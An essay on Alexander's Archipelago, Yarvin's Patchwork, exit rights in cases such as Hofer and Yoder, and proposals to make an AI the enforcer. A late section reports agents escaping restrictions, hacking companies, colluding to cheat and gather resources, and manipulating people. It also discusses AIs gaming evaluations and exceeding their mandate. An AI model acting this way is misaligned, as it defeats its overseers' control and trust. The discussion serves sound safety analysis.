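### Who runs UniGov?

Alexander doesn't explain how people choose or remove UniGov's officials. He says only that people in his "fantasy" love UniGov. The Christians don't think atheists are using it to steal their children, and the capitalists don't think it is a socialist plot to raise taxes. Rival communities oppose each other only as Democrats and Republicans do, as members of one country, though that comparison is less reassuring now than it was in 2014.

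In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a critic on the discussion forum LessWrong asks who would join the military, who would command it, and who would write the curriculum. The critic calls the arrangement taxation without representation and concludes that the islands hardly matter and the government decides everything. That goes too far, because a community would still settle nearly everything about its members' daily lives. But who would control the government is a good question, and the commenters who defended Alexander didn't answer it.

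In the story, nobody needs to question the enforcer, because the wizard is stronger than everyone and has no wish to rule. Anyone who builds an archipelago without a wizard has to find another enforcer with both qualities.

The Archipelago may once have had a real enforcer, in an online role-playing game that Alexander started in 2011. He traces the idea to this game in a variant of *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* that somebody posted anonymously on a text-comparison site. About two dozen people played, and their states included liberal democracies, monastic orders, a tribe of violent cannibals and a copy of Plato's Republic in an underground cave. A world government protected each state and held it to the level of technology and magic it had asked for. "I granted myself absolute power," he writes, while another player won election as the democratic figurehead.

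The game went well for about a year and then faded. Several major players happened to leave at once, an older game revived, and Alexander had tried to shape the backstory more than some people liked. If the variant is genuine, it is a small piece of evidence that a well-meaning enforcer with total power and almost nothing at stake can still annoy some of the people under him by meddling.

### Patchwork, where nobody stands above the owners

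In his blog series *Patchwork*, written as Moldbug (2008), Curtis Yarvin had already imagined a world of small states with no UniGov. A company owns each territory, and its shareholders hire an executive with complete power over it. Residents sign a contract in which the company promises to treat them fairly and to let them leave with their property. Cave Complex later reprinted the series alongside Alexander's essay in *Patchwork, A Reader*.

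Yarvin admits that nobody can make the company keep its promise, so he relies on the profit motive. He argues that a company that trapped its residents would lose tourists and immigrants, its land would fall in value, and the people inside would work badly. He asks whether South Korea or North Korea is the more valuable real estate today.

North Korea is an awkward example for Yarvin, since its rulers have stayed in power for decades despite the cost. He could reply that they have no shareholders to dismiss them. But shareholders might also want the border shut. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* objects that a single owner or an alliance with a large enough majority could rewrite the company's constitution and abolish the right to leave.

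Alexander made a related point in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Moldbug Sold Out*. He argues that ordinary companies manage without separated powers because a state above them enforces their rules. He credits the early Yarvin with seeing that a company running a state would have no such enforcer above it. Yarvin proposed locking the army's weapons with cryptographic keys that the owners ultimately control, so that they could disarm an executive who turned on them. The locks would not protect residents if the owners mistreated them.

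Patchwork also has no capital that must take everyone, which is where UniGov would send people no other community accepts. Residents of Patchwork can leave only for a territory that will take them, and Yarvin saw that some people would be unprofitable everywhere. He expected charities to take in most of them. He suggested sealing the rest in cells for life with a virtual-reality world to live in, which he called the best "humane alternative to genocide" he could think of.

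### Would anyone move?

Alexander ended his essay doubting that Archipelago was a practical solution to anything. The world has no empty frontier to settle, and he had noticed that people make little use of the exit rights they already have.

Alexander saw very few Americans moving for political reasons, and no sign that the states were changing their policies to attract people. Yet Americans can get a passport fairly cheaply and go to any country that will take them. Canada is next door, mostly English-speaking and about as rich, and many Americans say they prefer its policies. Moving between the fifty states is easier still, and they differ on taxes, schools, crime and guns. Alexander thought few people moved because they have property, friends, family and jobs where they are, so only the very poor and the very rich find it easy to go.

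If that's right, UniGov's free ticket would help the daughter much more than it would help her parents' generation, because the fare was never what kept most people at home. Alexander's hope that exit would restrain oppressors would also be weaker, because a factory owner needn't worry about workers who could leave but almost never do.

Alexander returned to the puzzle in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should Strong Gods Bet On GDP?*, where he scored some American communities out of ten on how far they had separated from the mainstream. The Amish got ten, and ultra-Orthodox Jews and Mormons got nine. The Free State Project, which signed up about 20,000 libertarians to move to New Hampshire, got seven. His own circle of rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area got five, for its shared street, small school and choir. Even counting generously, he guessed that fewer than 10 percent of Americans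 belonged to any such community.

By then Alexander's best guess at the reason was money. Building a town is expensive, and most people have to live near a normal job. The rationalists had managed as well as they had because many of them worked in technology, which paid them well and had already brought them to the same place. He therefore expects more people to form communities if a future economy frees them from needing normal jobs. He acknowledges that the Amish are a problem for this theory, because they are poor and still form communities.

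A reader whose reply Astral Codex Ten republished thought Alexander had missed a lot of people. The reader belongs to a close community built around sword fighting, which acquaintances take for a weekend hobby, and suspects there are similar communities among knitting circles and softball teams. There may be, but a softball team doesn't write its members' laws or educate their children, so it falls short of being an island in the Archipelago.

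### A little more like an archipelago

Alexander gave up on the whole scheme but thought it would be good to move partway towards it. He started thinking about this because a Canadian province was trying to deny accreditation to a conservative Christian law school that forbade its students sex before marriage. Alexander disliked the school but thought it should be allowed to exist, since anyone who objected could go to one of dozens of others. He also had some hope for subcultures and the internet. The moderators of the sites he visited already had more influence over what he saw than American censorship law did.

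The LessWrong critic thinks that even this modest lesson doesn't follow. The critic argues that a utopia has to work in our world to tell us anything about it, and Archipelago couldn't, because it needs the wizard's blank slate. If all dogs were seven feet tall, the critic says, it would make sense to require training for every dog, but that is no argument for requiring it in our world. One commenter replied that no model applies in every respect, and that a model of the atom that explains chemical reactions isn't a bad model just because it fails to describe how electricity flows through wires. Another said that Archipelago is for judging whether a change would be a step towards it, as California or Texas leaving the United States would be.

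The commenters are right about models, but secession is a bad example. An independent Texas would be a step towards Patchwork, because it would add a self-governing community but remove the authority that could make Texas let people leave. The law school is a much better example, because it has its own rules and Canadian law still protects any student who wants to leave.

Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, applied the idea to running the forum. In *Meta-tations on Moderation*, Raemon (2018) wanted a "public archipelago" instead of one set of norms for everyone. Authors could set their own moderation standards for discussions under their posts, and readers who disliked one author's rules could comment on another's posts.

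Arnold had already proposed the same for clubs and meetups, saying he would rather see a hundred people try ten different experiments than all agree on one. A person can belong to several islands of this kind at once, but the islands are hard to keep separate. Arnold once asked people to commit firmly to attending an event or stay away, but he held it in a public space. Some people came who didn't know or care about the rule, and some of the more scrupulous stayed home. He knew of only a handful of cases.

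He thought his version needed some equivalent of UniGov, but a very small one, and suggested occasional large gatherings where people from different groups could meet and share ideas. An online group has no territory to invade, and its members can leave by closing a browser tab.

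## Why would anyone give the enforcer's job to an AI?

Human officials make poor substitutes for Alexander's wizard because they come from particular communities, they have families and debts, and many of them enjoy power. Several writers have therefore imagined giving the job to a very capable AI, either as a thought experiment or as a serious proposal.

### An operating system for the world

Yudkowsky's Sysop is the oldest of these proposals. He described it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length work mostly about how to build an AI whose goals stay good even when its programmers make mistakes.

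On a shared computer, each user can do as they like with their own files but can't delete anybody else's. The system blocks the attempt rather than punishing the user afterward. In the Sysop scenario, a superintelligence would manage the physical world in much the same way. People could do what they wanted with themselves and their own resources, but an attempt to harm an unwilling person would fail.

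Ordinary governments mostly punish people after they do harm, and UniGov threatens to burn the city of anyone who stops a daughter from leaving. The Sysop would prevent the harm, so it would rarely have to punish anybody. But it would have to be able to check every action before it happened.

The Sysop also protects individuals rather than communities. A strict religious order could exist under it, but the order's rules would bind each member only as long as she accepted them. If she changed her mind, she could ignore the rules without needing an embassy. This makes the right of exit about as strong as it could be, but it makes self-rule weak, since a community could do little to a member who stopped agreeing except ask her to leave.

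### Sectors under a benevolent dictator

Max Tegmark's version, in *Life 3.0* (2017), looks much more like an archipelago. His "benevolent dictator" scenario is one of a dozen possible futures he describes without recommending any. A superintelligence runs the earth and divides it into sectors, including ones for knowledge, art, pleasure, religion, games and wildlife, and a prison. People can move between all the sectors except the prison whenever they like, and transport is fast enough for weekend trips.

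The AI enforces two levels of rules. Universal rules apply everywhere and forbid people from harming each other, making weapons or trying to build a rival superintelligence. Local rules apply in a single sector and reflect that sector's morality, so a religious sector may have many.

Tegmark's AI also carries out every punishment, because a human who punished another human would break the universal rule against harm. Anyone who breaks a local rule can choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. In his example, two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to jail, or leave and never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. He also has the AI give all children a basic education, in which they learn that other sectors exist and that they may move. Three years earlier, Alexander had described UniGov giving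 children nearly the same class.

UniGov, however, leaves each community to enforce its own laws. Tegmark's AI enforces them all, so it would jail the two women in one sector for conduct that it would protect in the next. This spares people from brutal local police. But a community can't punish anyone without the AI's cooperation, and people seem to choose among the sectors more than they govern them. Tegmark expects some inhabitants to complain that, though comfortable, they have lost the freedom to shape their society.

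He also describes a superintelligence with a far smaller job, which he calls the gatekeeper. It interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. It wouldn't guarantee exit or keep the peace, and people would be free to govern themselves well or badly. Nozick's and Alexander's lists don't include the gatekeeper's task, but an enforcer in a world with advanced AI would almost certainly need to do it, because a community that built its own superintelligence might soon be stronger than the enforcer.

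### Worlds that take up no land

The philosopher John Danaher returned to Nozick in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that machines will take over most work, and that people should respond by looking for a good life in games and virtual worlds. He uses "virtual" broadly, to cover activities with artificial stakes as well as headset simulations. Nozick's framework appeals to him because it doesn't require everyone to want the same virtual world.

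Virtual worlds would remove several of the obstacles that Nozick listed between his model and real life. They don't pollute each other or fight over borders. A new one doesn't need an empty island, and moving to it could require only logging off and on. They might also solve the shortage of companions, if artificial characters could replace people who don't want to come. If those characters had minds, Nozick's ban on contented slaves would be more than a technical fix to his model, because somebody really would be creating people who wanted only to serve them.

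Danaher focuses more on how people should live without work than on who would police them. Members of the virtual worlds decide almost everything for themselves, but the worlds run on physical machines, and whoever controls those machines can change or switch off any of the worlds. An archipelago of virtual worlds on shared computers would need a system operator to run those computers.

### Alexander's five designs

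By 2026 the idea had moved from thought experiments into an argument about what AI companies were planning. Humanity's deliberate transfer of ultimate political control to AI is usually called handover. Alexander defended handover, with conditions, in *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026.

In *AI*, the opening post of a newsletter series on the subject, Alexander separates two views that critics tend to treat as one, according to Parekh (2026). Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that well-behaved AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander rejects successionism but finds handoverism plausible.

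He offers five designs, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names are mostly allusions. Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic, and for decades its army removed elected governments that it thought had betrayed his principles. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave politics to people and step in only to defend the constitution. President Claude is named after Anthropic's AI model and suggests an AI in an office that a human now holds. Parliament of Angels suggests several AIs sharing power.

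The Night Watchman shares its name with the minimal, or night-watchman, state and is the closest of the five to the enforcer of an archipelago. If the AI did only what such a state does, humans would still make every other political decision. The AI wouldn't teach UniGov's compulsory class or run its capital, and it wouldn't need a definition of a good life.

Parekh's illustration puts the five designs on a slider from human control to God, with the Night Watchman in fourth place. The slider makes more sense as a measure of how hard the AI would be to overrule than of how much it would do, because the Night Watchman is the smallest government of the five. Voters can remove a president who does a great deal, but they couldn't remove a night watchman that had all the weapons, even if it hardly ever used them.

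Alexander nevertheless seems to prefer letting a godlike AI decide how to arrange the world. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, reads him that way in *Handing over humanity* (2026), though she adds that she may have misunderstood him. Parekh reads him the same way without that caveat. In the passage Teslo quotes, Alexander supposes that people have built such an AI and become convinced that it is fully aligned, meaning that it has the goals they hoped to give it. He would then rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and asks why people shouldn't just prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

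The argument is hard to fault if the AI is wiser than people and wants what is good for them. A limit on such an AI's powers would matter only when it stopped the AI from doing something good. For example, an AI kept to the night watchman's job would have to stand by while a community ruined itself through an avoidable mistake.

The condition is the weak point, and Teslo asks how anyone could establish it. A narrow mandate is partial insurance against being wrong. An AI with bad enough goals would ignore its mandate as soon as it could, but the mandate helps when an AI faithfully does what people tell it but has mistaken or parochial ideas about how they should live. Such cases seem quite likely, since the AI would learn its ideas of a good life from a small number of companies in a few places.

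Alexander's preference also differs greatly from the proposal in his 2014 essay. He designed Archipelago so that Christians, atheists, capitalists and socialists could live in peace without first agreeing on what is good. A godlike AI might well decide that an archipelago was the best arrangement for them, but the communities would then last only as long as the AI believed that.

### Why an AI might do the job better

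Kukathas doubted that a state would ever stay in the background, because it has interests of its own and the force to pursue them. An AI enforcer might not have those interests. Officials want salaries, pensions and jobs for their relatives, which the communities have to pay for. An AI has no use for a village's orchards or savings. If it had its own power stations and robots, it might not need to tax anybody, which would save the settlement of contemplatives that Kukathas worried about.

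An AI's lack of greed is a real advantage, but a smaller one than it seems. The AI still needs electricity, chips and somewhere to put them, and it can use more of them the more thoroughly it does its job. The company or government that trained it could also teach it to favour their friends, and it would then serve those friends very effectively even if it had no interests of its own.

An AI enforcer differs most from a human one in monitoring. Suppose UniGov wanted one official on watch for every hundred people in the world, day and night. With eight billion people, that makes 80 million posts. Each post must be covered 168 hours a week, and an official works about forty, so UniGov would have to employ roughly 340 million watchers. East Germany's secret police, at the end, had about ninety thousand full-time staff for sixteen million people. An AI could listen for calls for help in every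 house on earth for the price of the computing, and it wouldn't get bored, fall asleep or take bribes.

The drawback of this monitoring is that the AI would be watching people even in their homes, such as when a family is at dinner. Nozick named his closed worlds after East Berlin, whose government also watched people, though it did so to keep them in rather than to make sure they could leave. A settlement that had given up modern technology couldn't accept the sensors without ceasing to be the settlement its members chose. The AI could instead respond only when somebody called it. That would protect people's privacy, but a father who locks his daughter in her room can also take away whatever she would use to call.

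An AI could also treat like cases alike. UniGov would need thousands of human officials to staff every embassy, and they would disagree about whether a father who threatens never to speak to his daughter again is coercing her. Copies of one AI would apply the same standard. People could also test that standard beforehand by giving the AI ten thousand imaginary disputes, then changing "Christian" to "atheist" in each and checking whether any rulings changed. This test wouldn't work on a human judge, who would remember the earlier version and guess the purpose.

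But consistent rulings can still be wrong. When human judges disagree, people can see that a question is difficult, and a later court can pick the better answer. If every judge is a copy of the same AI, every embassy will make the same mistake about what counts as coercion at once, and nobody will have a better ruling to compare it with. The essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, goes further and denies that there is any neutral standard to apply, because there is "no view from nowhere about humanity". For example, a liberal family and a traditional one can agree on a rule against coercion and still disagree about whether shunning a daughter breaks it.

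An economy run by superintelligent machines could presumably afford to give people who leave much more help than UniGov does. UniGov pays the fare and gives ships to groups that want to settle empty land. The richer economy could also provide a house in the new place and the roads, clinics and schools to go with it. If Alexander is right that money is what keeps most Americans out of separate communities, cheap construction and an income without work would do more for the right of exit than embassies would, but they wouldn't do much for someone whose parents and friends are all staying behind.

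Wealth of this kind is a reason to have AI, but a community could gain it without putting an AI in charge. A human government could use AIs to build ships and houses, listen for calls for help, and draft consistent rulings, while people made the final decisions. The case for an AI enforcer over a human one with good tools depends on advantages that human control would undermine. One is the absence of personal interest, which is lost if the people giving the orders have interests of their own. Another is the ability to keep a promise for longer than any human institution has.

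### A constitution that outlasts its founders

A right of exit has to protect people who aren't born yet. The founders of a human UniGov might sincerely intend it to, but they will die, and their successors will reinterpret the rules, lose interest in them or find them inconvenient. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could prevent this drift. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean roughly AI that can do all the mental work humans can. They think institutions built on it could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

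Part of the argument is that digital information can stay exactly the same for as long as somebody maintains it, because a computer can keep several copies in different places, compare them regularly and repair any that differ. Suppose a given character in the constitution has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted in any one copy between two checks. With three independent copies, the majority will be wrong only if that character is corrupted in at least two of them before the next check, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred thousand trillion.

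Constitutions mostly change through interpretation, and storing the text perfectly doesn't settle what the words mean. The founders of an archipelago might write that nobody may prevent a member from leaving. Three centuries later, a community might offer its teenagers a pleasant drug that removes any wish to live elsewhere. The founders' text doesn't mention the drug, and people with a stake in whether it's allowed will read the text however suits them.

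Finnveden and his colleagues propose storing minds along with the text. The founders could preserve an AI that understands in great detail what they meant, or perhaps a working computer model of a founder's brain. When a hard case came up, the institution would start a copy of this mind, explain the case and ask for a ruling. It could then reset the copy so that centuries of hearing cases would not gradually change the judge's values. Other AIs could learn and adapt in their daily work, and the institution would compare their decisions with the original's to catch any drift.

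Someone also has to carry out the rulings. Human rulers depend on soldiers and clerks, who may refuse, rebel or demand something in return. If AIs did all of that work and were each committed to the constitution, the institution wouldn't need human cooperation. If it was also much stronger than any rival, nobody could overthrow it from outside. Natural disasters wouldn't end it either, provided it kept its copies far enough apart.

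An AI enforcer could keep the right to leave, and its interpretation, the same for ten thousand years, which no human government could honestly promise. A girl born in a strict community at the end of that time could leave on the same terms as one born today.

However, a stored judge from the 2030s that wakes up in 2400 won't know what the drug is, how the community lives or what has happened in between, so somebody has to tell it. Whoever prepares that account can influence the ruling without changing the judge's values, just as a lawyer can influence a court by choosing which facts it hears. The institution could have several AIs prepare rival accounts, but the judge would still depend on them for everything it knew about the world after the 2030s.

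*AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be possible and doesn't claim that it would be good. The method preserves a bad rule as faithfully as a good one. If the founders wrote that parents may decide what their children learn about the outside world, children ten thousand generations later would still live under that rule. Nozick wanted to make only the framework's voluntary character permanent and to let people try different versions of the rest. An AI could preserve a short constitution of that kind, along with a procedure for amending everything else. Nobody could then change that procedure, so the founders would have to get it right the first time.

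The argument also assumes that people know how to make an AI that is really committed to the text they give it. If they don't, the same machinery would preserve whatever the AI is committed to instead.

### If superintelligence comes anyway

Many people who expect a handover think there will be no other choice once superintelligence exists, rather than seeing it as an improvement on human government. Teslo reports that someone building such systems at one of the large AI companies told her a handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but that "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". He considered it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

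In an archipelago, the enforcer has to be stronger than any community and any likely alliance of them. If communities can have superintelligences, a human government with ordinary weapons won't be stronger than they are. So the enforcer must either have a superintelligence too or prevent everyone from building one. If it has one that is far more capable than the officials who are supposed to direct it, it isn't clear how long they would stay in control.

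Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes the idea of a handover but reaches a similar conclusion. Every alternative he has seen seems to him either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AIs. He thinks most AI companies talk vaguely about doing something democratic because they know people don't want a handover and they have nothing better to offer.

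It's hard to tell how many people hold the view. Teslo's impression, after three weeks of conversations in San Francisco, is that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside AI companies accepts some version of it, as does a higher share of those in core roles inside them. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he or his company supports a handover. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. Williams also says that handover is extremely unpopular with the public.

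Teslo complains that nobody has explained how most of humanity would give its consent. This matters for an archipelago because its whole justification is that people chose the rules they live under. People could choose their communities, but only after a few companies and governments had chosen the enforcer for them.

Zhou objects to the whole idea because he thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of conflicting wills, so there is no single human will for an AI to carry out. He adds that a permanent peace between those wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it, and that no single force could deserve authority over all the wills.

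An archipelago partly meets Zhou's objection, because its enforcer doesn't need to discover what humanity wants. It only has to keep people who want different things from attacking or imprisoning each other. But some people would still lose permanently. They include Nozick's imperialists, with whom few people will sympathize, and anyone who wants to help decide where humanity as a whole is going. Zhou is in the second group. He writes that he doesn't consent, and he couldn't move anywhere outside the enforcer's reach.

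### Would an AI keep to the job?

All the advantages of an AI enforcer depend on it doing what its makers intended. Within a few years of proposing the Sysop, Yudkowsky was complaining that arguments about what a friendly superintelligence ought to do were a distraction. He thought the designer's good intentions would make no difference to the outcome until somebody solved the technical problem of giving a superintelligence any particular goal.

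That problem is still open. In 2026 it became possible to observe how AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) behave when given access to real systems.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name, reports that agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began to break out of their restrictions in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. According to the post, groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access, and some of them chose leaders. It also describes a similar incident involving Anthropic, in which agents manipulated people. The three writers campaign against superintelligence, and their account reflects that.

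They add that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and that outsiders learned in August that things had been much worse than its first announcements implied.

This would be worrying in an enforcer even if the AI didn't hate people. An agent with a task to finish has a reason to get more resources and access than its makers gave it. An AI told to keep every embassy open might take control of a community's police because that would make the embassies easier to reach. The slow disclosure is worrying too, because people in an archipelago would depend largely on the enforcer itself to find out what it was doing in distant places.

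The incidents suggest that in 2026 a leading developer couldn't reliably keep its own agents within their limits. They don't show that a future enforcer would exceed its role. A list of bad incidents leaves out the tasks that went normally, so it doesn't show how often agents misbehave, and a company building a guardian would presumably train it differently from an agent whose job is to finish tasks.

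Alexander would give the AI control of the world only after people were convinced it was fully aligned, and testing is one of the main ways they could try to find out. But an AI that recognized the ten thousand imaginary disputes as a test could give the answers its testers wanted. A candidate for enforcer would be especially hard to test because people most need to know how it would act once nobody could overrule it, and they can't give it that power for a trial period and be sure of getting it back.

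## What makes a right to leave real?

Even an AI that reliably enforced the right to leave would need a standard for when someone is free to leave. Political theorists have argued about this since the early 1990s, mostly with existing religious and ethnic minorities in mind.

### Free to leave at any price

Chandran Kukathas requires the least for a right to leave to be real, in his article "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992) and later in *The Liberal Archipelago*. He argues that because people are free to associate, they are also free to stop. In passages quoted in Fagan's *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (2006), Kukathas calls leaving "the individual's only fundamental right" and says that it holds whether or not the community recognizes it. A member may leave simply because she wants to, without proving that anyone mistreated her.

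Kukathas accepts that, as a result, communities in his archipelago may leave their children illiterate, arrange their marriages and refuse them conventional medicine, and that outsiders must not step in.

Kukathas also denies that having more to lose by leaving makes anyone less free. A monk of seventy with no savings would lose far more by leaving his monastery than a novice of twenty, but in his view both are free to go if nobody would stop them. He says upbringing doesn't make people less free either, because freedom depends on whether they may act on their preferences, not on how they came to have them.

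He does think that leavers need a wider society that is open to them, which is more than Nozick promised. A post on the economics site Econlib (2010) defends the position of Amish women on similar grounds, arguing that nobody threatens them with violence if they leave. It adds that an Amish girl who marries an Amish boy knows what she is getting into, so her consent means something despite her upbringing. It would surely matter if 90 percent of people were Amish, a possibility the post raises, because a woman who left one Amish district would mostly find others.

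### People who can't bring themselves to go

The legal philosopher Leslie Green objected in "Internal Minorities and Their Rights" (1994) that minorities have minorities of their own, such as the gay members of a conservative church. The reasons for protecting the church from the majority are also reasons for protecting those members from the church. Green grants that they can often leave, but leaving a religion or culture is wrenching, risky and disorienting, so remaining in one doesn't show that a member stayed voluntarily or gave up her other rights. He warns that a society that ignored the rights of these internal minorities could become "a mosaic of tyrannies."

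In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Susan Moller Okin argues that the members with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry young to husbands their parents choose, and learn from infancy that their role is to serve. By the time a woman is old enough to use her right of exit, she may have three children, no money and little confidence in her own judgement. Okin adds that this weakens her influence at home and in the community, because a husband or a council of elders has less reason to listen to someone who can't leave.

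Fagan's main example comes from Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. Dutch law lets them divorce like anyone else. But as Fagan describes it, their religion forbids divorce and remarriage, their standing as grown women depends on being married, and their parents would be disgraced if they came home. One Hindu woman he quotes describes her culture as "like blood coursing through every vein in my body." Fagan says a community may forbid something, it may threaten to banish anyone who does it, or leaving may mean losing one's sense of who one is. He thinks a right of exit helps with the first two obstacles but does little about the third.

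This evidence comes from one setting, and Fagan concedes that many people leave such communities and build good lives. But it shows that people with the same legal right can have very different chances of using it.

Kukathas can reply that he never said leaving was easy. He also points out that much of what people do, including what they cherish most, comes from whim and accident rather than reflection. If a woman is unfree because she has never considered leaving, so is nearly everybody. He also distrusts people who would step in to rescue her. For much of the twentieth century, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families, and many of the officials believed they were helping.

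Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, criticizes scholars in this debate for overlooking how the state itself helps make women vulnerable inside their groups. An archipelago's enforcer would play a similar part if it recognized a community's charter and defended its borders, because doing so would help keep that community's rulers in power.

Kukathas's point about preferences seems the weakest of his replies. By that reasoning, a woman would be free even if her community had deliberately raised her never to want anything else, which is the kind of conditioning Nozick had to rule out in his model. Kukathas's distrust of rescuers is harder to answer, and it matters more when the rescuer is much stronger than any government has been.

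### Galston's conditions

The political theorist William Galston wanted illiberal groups to have a good deal of room, but he thought a right of exit needed more than an unlocked door. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) he listed four conditions:

- Knowledge: people have a chance to learn about other ways of life.
- Capacity: they are able to assess those alternatives if they ever want to.
- Psychological freedom: nobody has brainwashed them or coerced them by means short of physical force.
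- Fitness: they could take part effectively in at least some other way of life.

None of these requires anyone to examine her life or choose it for herself. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* sets a similarly modest goal for schools, which is to give pupils a reasonable ability to leave a community when membership becomes too painful. Pupils needn't become rational choosers of their beliefs.

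Galston's list doesn't mention money, which was what the best-known court case about leaving was about.

### Leaving with nothing

The Hutterites are a Christian group who farm in colonies and own everything in common. In the 1960s some members of the Interlake Colony in Manitoba joined a different church, and the colony expelled them. They had worked there all their lives and asked the courts for a share of the colony's assets. But they had signed articles under which anyone who left or was expelled got nothing. They objected that a member could never leave without abandoning everything, even the clothes on his back.

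In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada sided with the colony. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church can't make rules that take that freedom away from its members. He thought the colony had made leaving "as nearly impossible as can be."

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British political philosopher Brian Barry divides the losses people suffer when they leave a group, which he calls costs, into three kinds. Intrinsic costs are part of leaving itself. For example, an excommunicated Catholic can no longer receive the sacraments, and no government could restore them. Associative costs come from other people acting within their rights, such as when former friends stop visiting. A government could try to prevent these but shouldn't, because it would have to force people to keep company with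 someone they want to avoid. External costs are losses that the group has no right to impose, such as when an employer fires a worker for leaving the employer's church. Barry thinks a third party may prevent or compensate for only the external costs.

In a chapter of his book reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike 2003), Barry says that a group may make membership depend on obeying unequal rules, but that people who leave or are expelled must not suffer "gratuitous losses." He compares modern defenses of the right of exit to the Peace of Augsburg, the 1555 settlement that let each German prince fix the religion of his own territory. Subjects who disagreed could emigrate once they had paid their debts to the prince. Germany therefore already had something like an archipelago with a right of exit, but some people could never afford to use it.

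Alexander left open which costs of leaving the enforcer should remedy, and Barry's scheme offers an answer. If a father says he will never speak to his daughter again if she leaves, that is an associative cost, and the enforcer should let him. If he also empties her bank account, the enforcer should make him pay the money back.

The Hutterite case is harder to classify. The men in *Hofer* lost the fellowship of their church and the company of their neighbours, and on Barry's view nobody could rightly compensate them for either. They also lost the product of decades of work. That loss looks like an external cost, but common ownership is a religious duty for Hutterites, and a right to withdraw a share would give each member a private stake in the community's property.

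Suppose a colony of a hundred people has land, barns and machinery worth $20 million. If ten people left in one year and each took an equal share of $200,000, the colony would have to find $2 million, probably by selling land. That would make the remaining members poorer and give them a reason to leave before the next sale. A fixed grant of $20,000 each would cost the colony $200,000. The grant wouldn't be a fair return on a working life, but it would pay for a room, some clothes and several months to find a job.

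The same court, the Supreme Court of Canada, later heard a dispute at another colony, Lakeside. According to the court, the colony treated a man named Hofer and three members who supported him as having removed themselves from membership, without notifying them of any meeting about it. The colony also told three young people who were not yet members to leave. Alexi's *The courts may not intervene in religious matters* explains that Canadian courts stay out of doctrine but will act when civil or property rights are at stake. In 1992 the court refused to enforce the expulsions because the members had not had proper notice. Together, the two decisions mean that a colony must give members a fair hearing before expelling them, but does not have to give them anything when they go.

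### Two more years of school

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) is the main American case about a community that limits what its children learn. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish and Mennonite fathers took theirs out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, because they believed that high school would draw the children away from the faith. A local court fined each father five dollars. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed the convictions. The state appealed, and the US Supreme Court also ruled for the fathers.

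Wisconsin argued that some of these children would leave the Amish and would then need an education. The court answered that there was no specific evidence of many people leaving, and no evidence that those who left became a burden. They knew how to farm and were used to hard work. The court thought that one or two more years of school would add little to that and could seriously damage the community.

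The court may have been right about fitness by Galston's standard, which requires only that a person could manage *some* other way of life. An Amish boy of eighteen could get work on a building site, though he couldn't easily become a doctor. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, said that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. Only one child had testified, and Douglas said the court should find out what the children wanted before it let their parents decide.

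Douglas's remedy puts a fourteen-year-old in a difficult position, because she is asked in open court whether she agrees with her parents' religion and then has to go home with them.

### How many leave, and what stops the others?

At about sixteen, many Amish teenagers enter a period called rumspringa, or "running around." *Consenting Adults* (Mazie, 2005) describes them as free of the church's rules for a year or more, when they can try cars, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to be baptized. Only those who explicitly choose baptism become members. The church shuns people who leave after baptism but not those who leave before it, so baptism makes leaving much harder.

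Researchers at Elizabethtown College who track the Amish population estimate that about 85 percent or more of Amish children eventually join the church. That means about one in seven leaves, so leaving is possible. Charles Hurst and David McConnell's *An Amish Paradox* (2010), a study of the Amish settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, found that the strict Andy Weaver churches keep well over nine in ten of their children, and the more permissive New Order churches closer to six in ten.

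Kukathas could take those figures as a sign that strict communities satisfy their members. Okin could say that strict communities are better at making their children unable to leave. Both explanations predict the same number of leavers, so a count can't show which is right.

Jehovah's Witnesses shun baptized members who leave, often including close relatives, yet a 2014 Pew Research Center survey found that only about a third of Americans raised as Witnesses still belonged. Unlike most Amish children, most Witness children go to ordinary schools, speak the same language as their neighbours and later work for ordinary employers. The two groups differ in many other ways, but the comparison weakly suggests that being shunned is less of a barrier to leaving than having no schooling, acquaintances or work outside the community.

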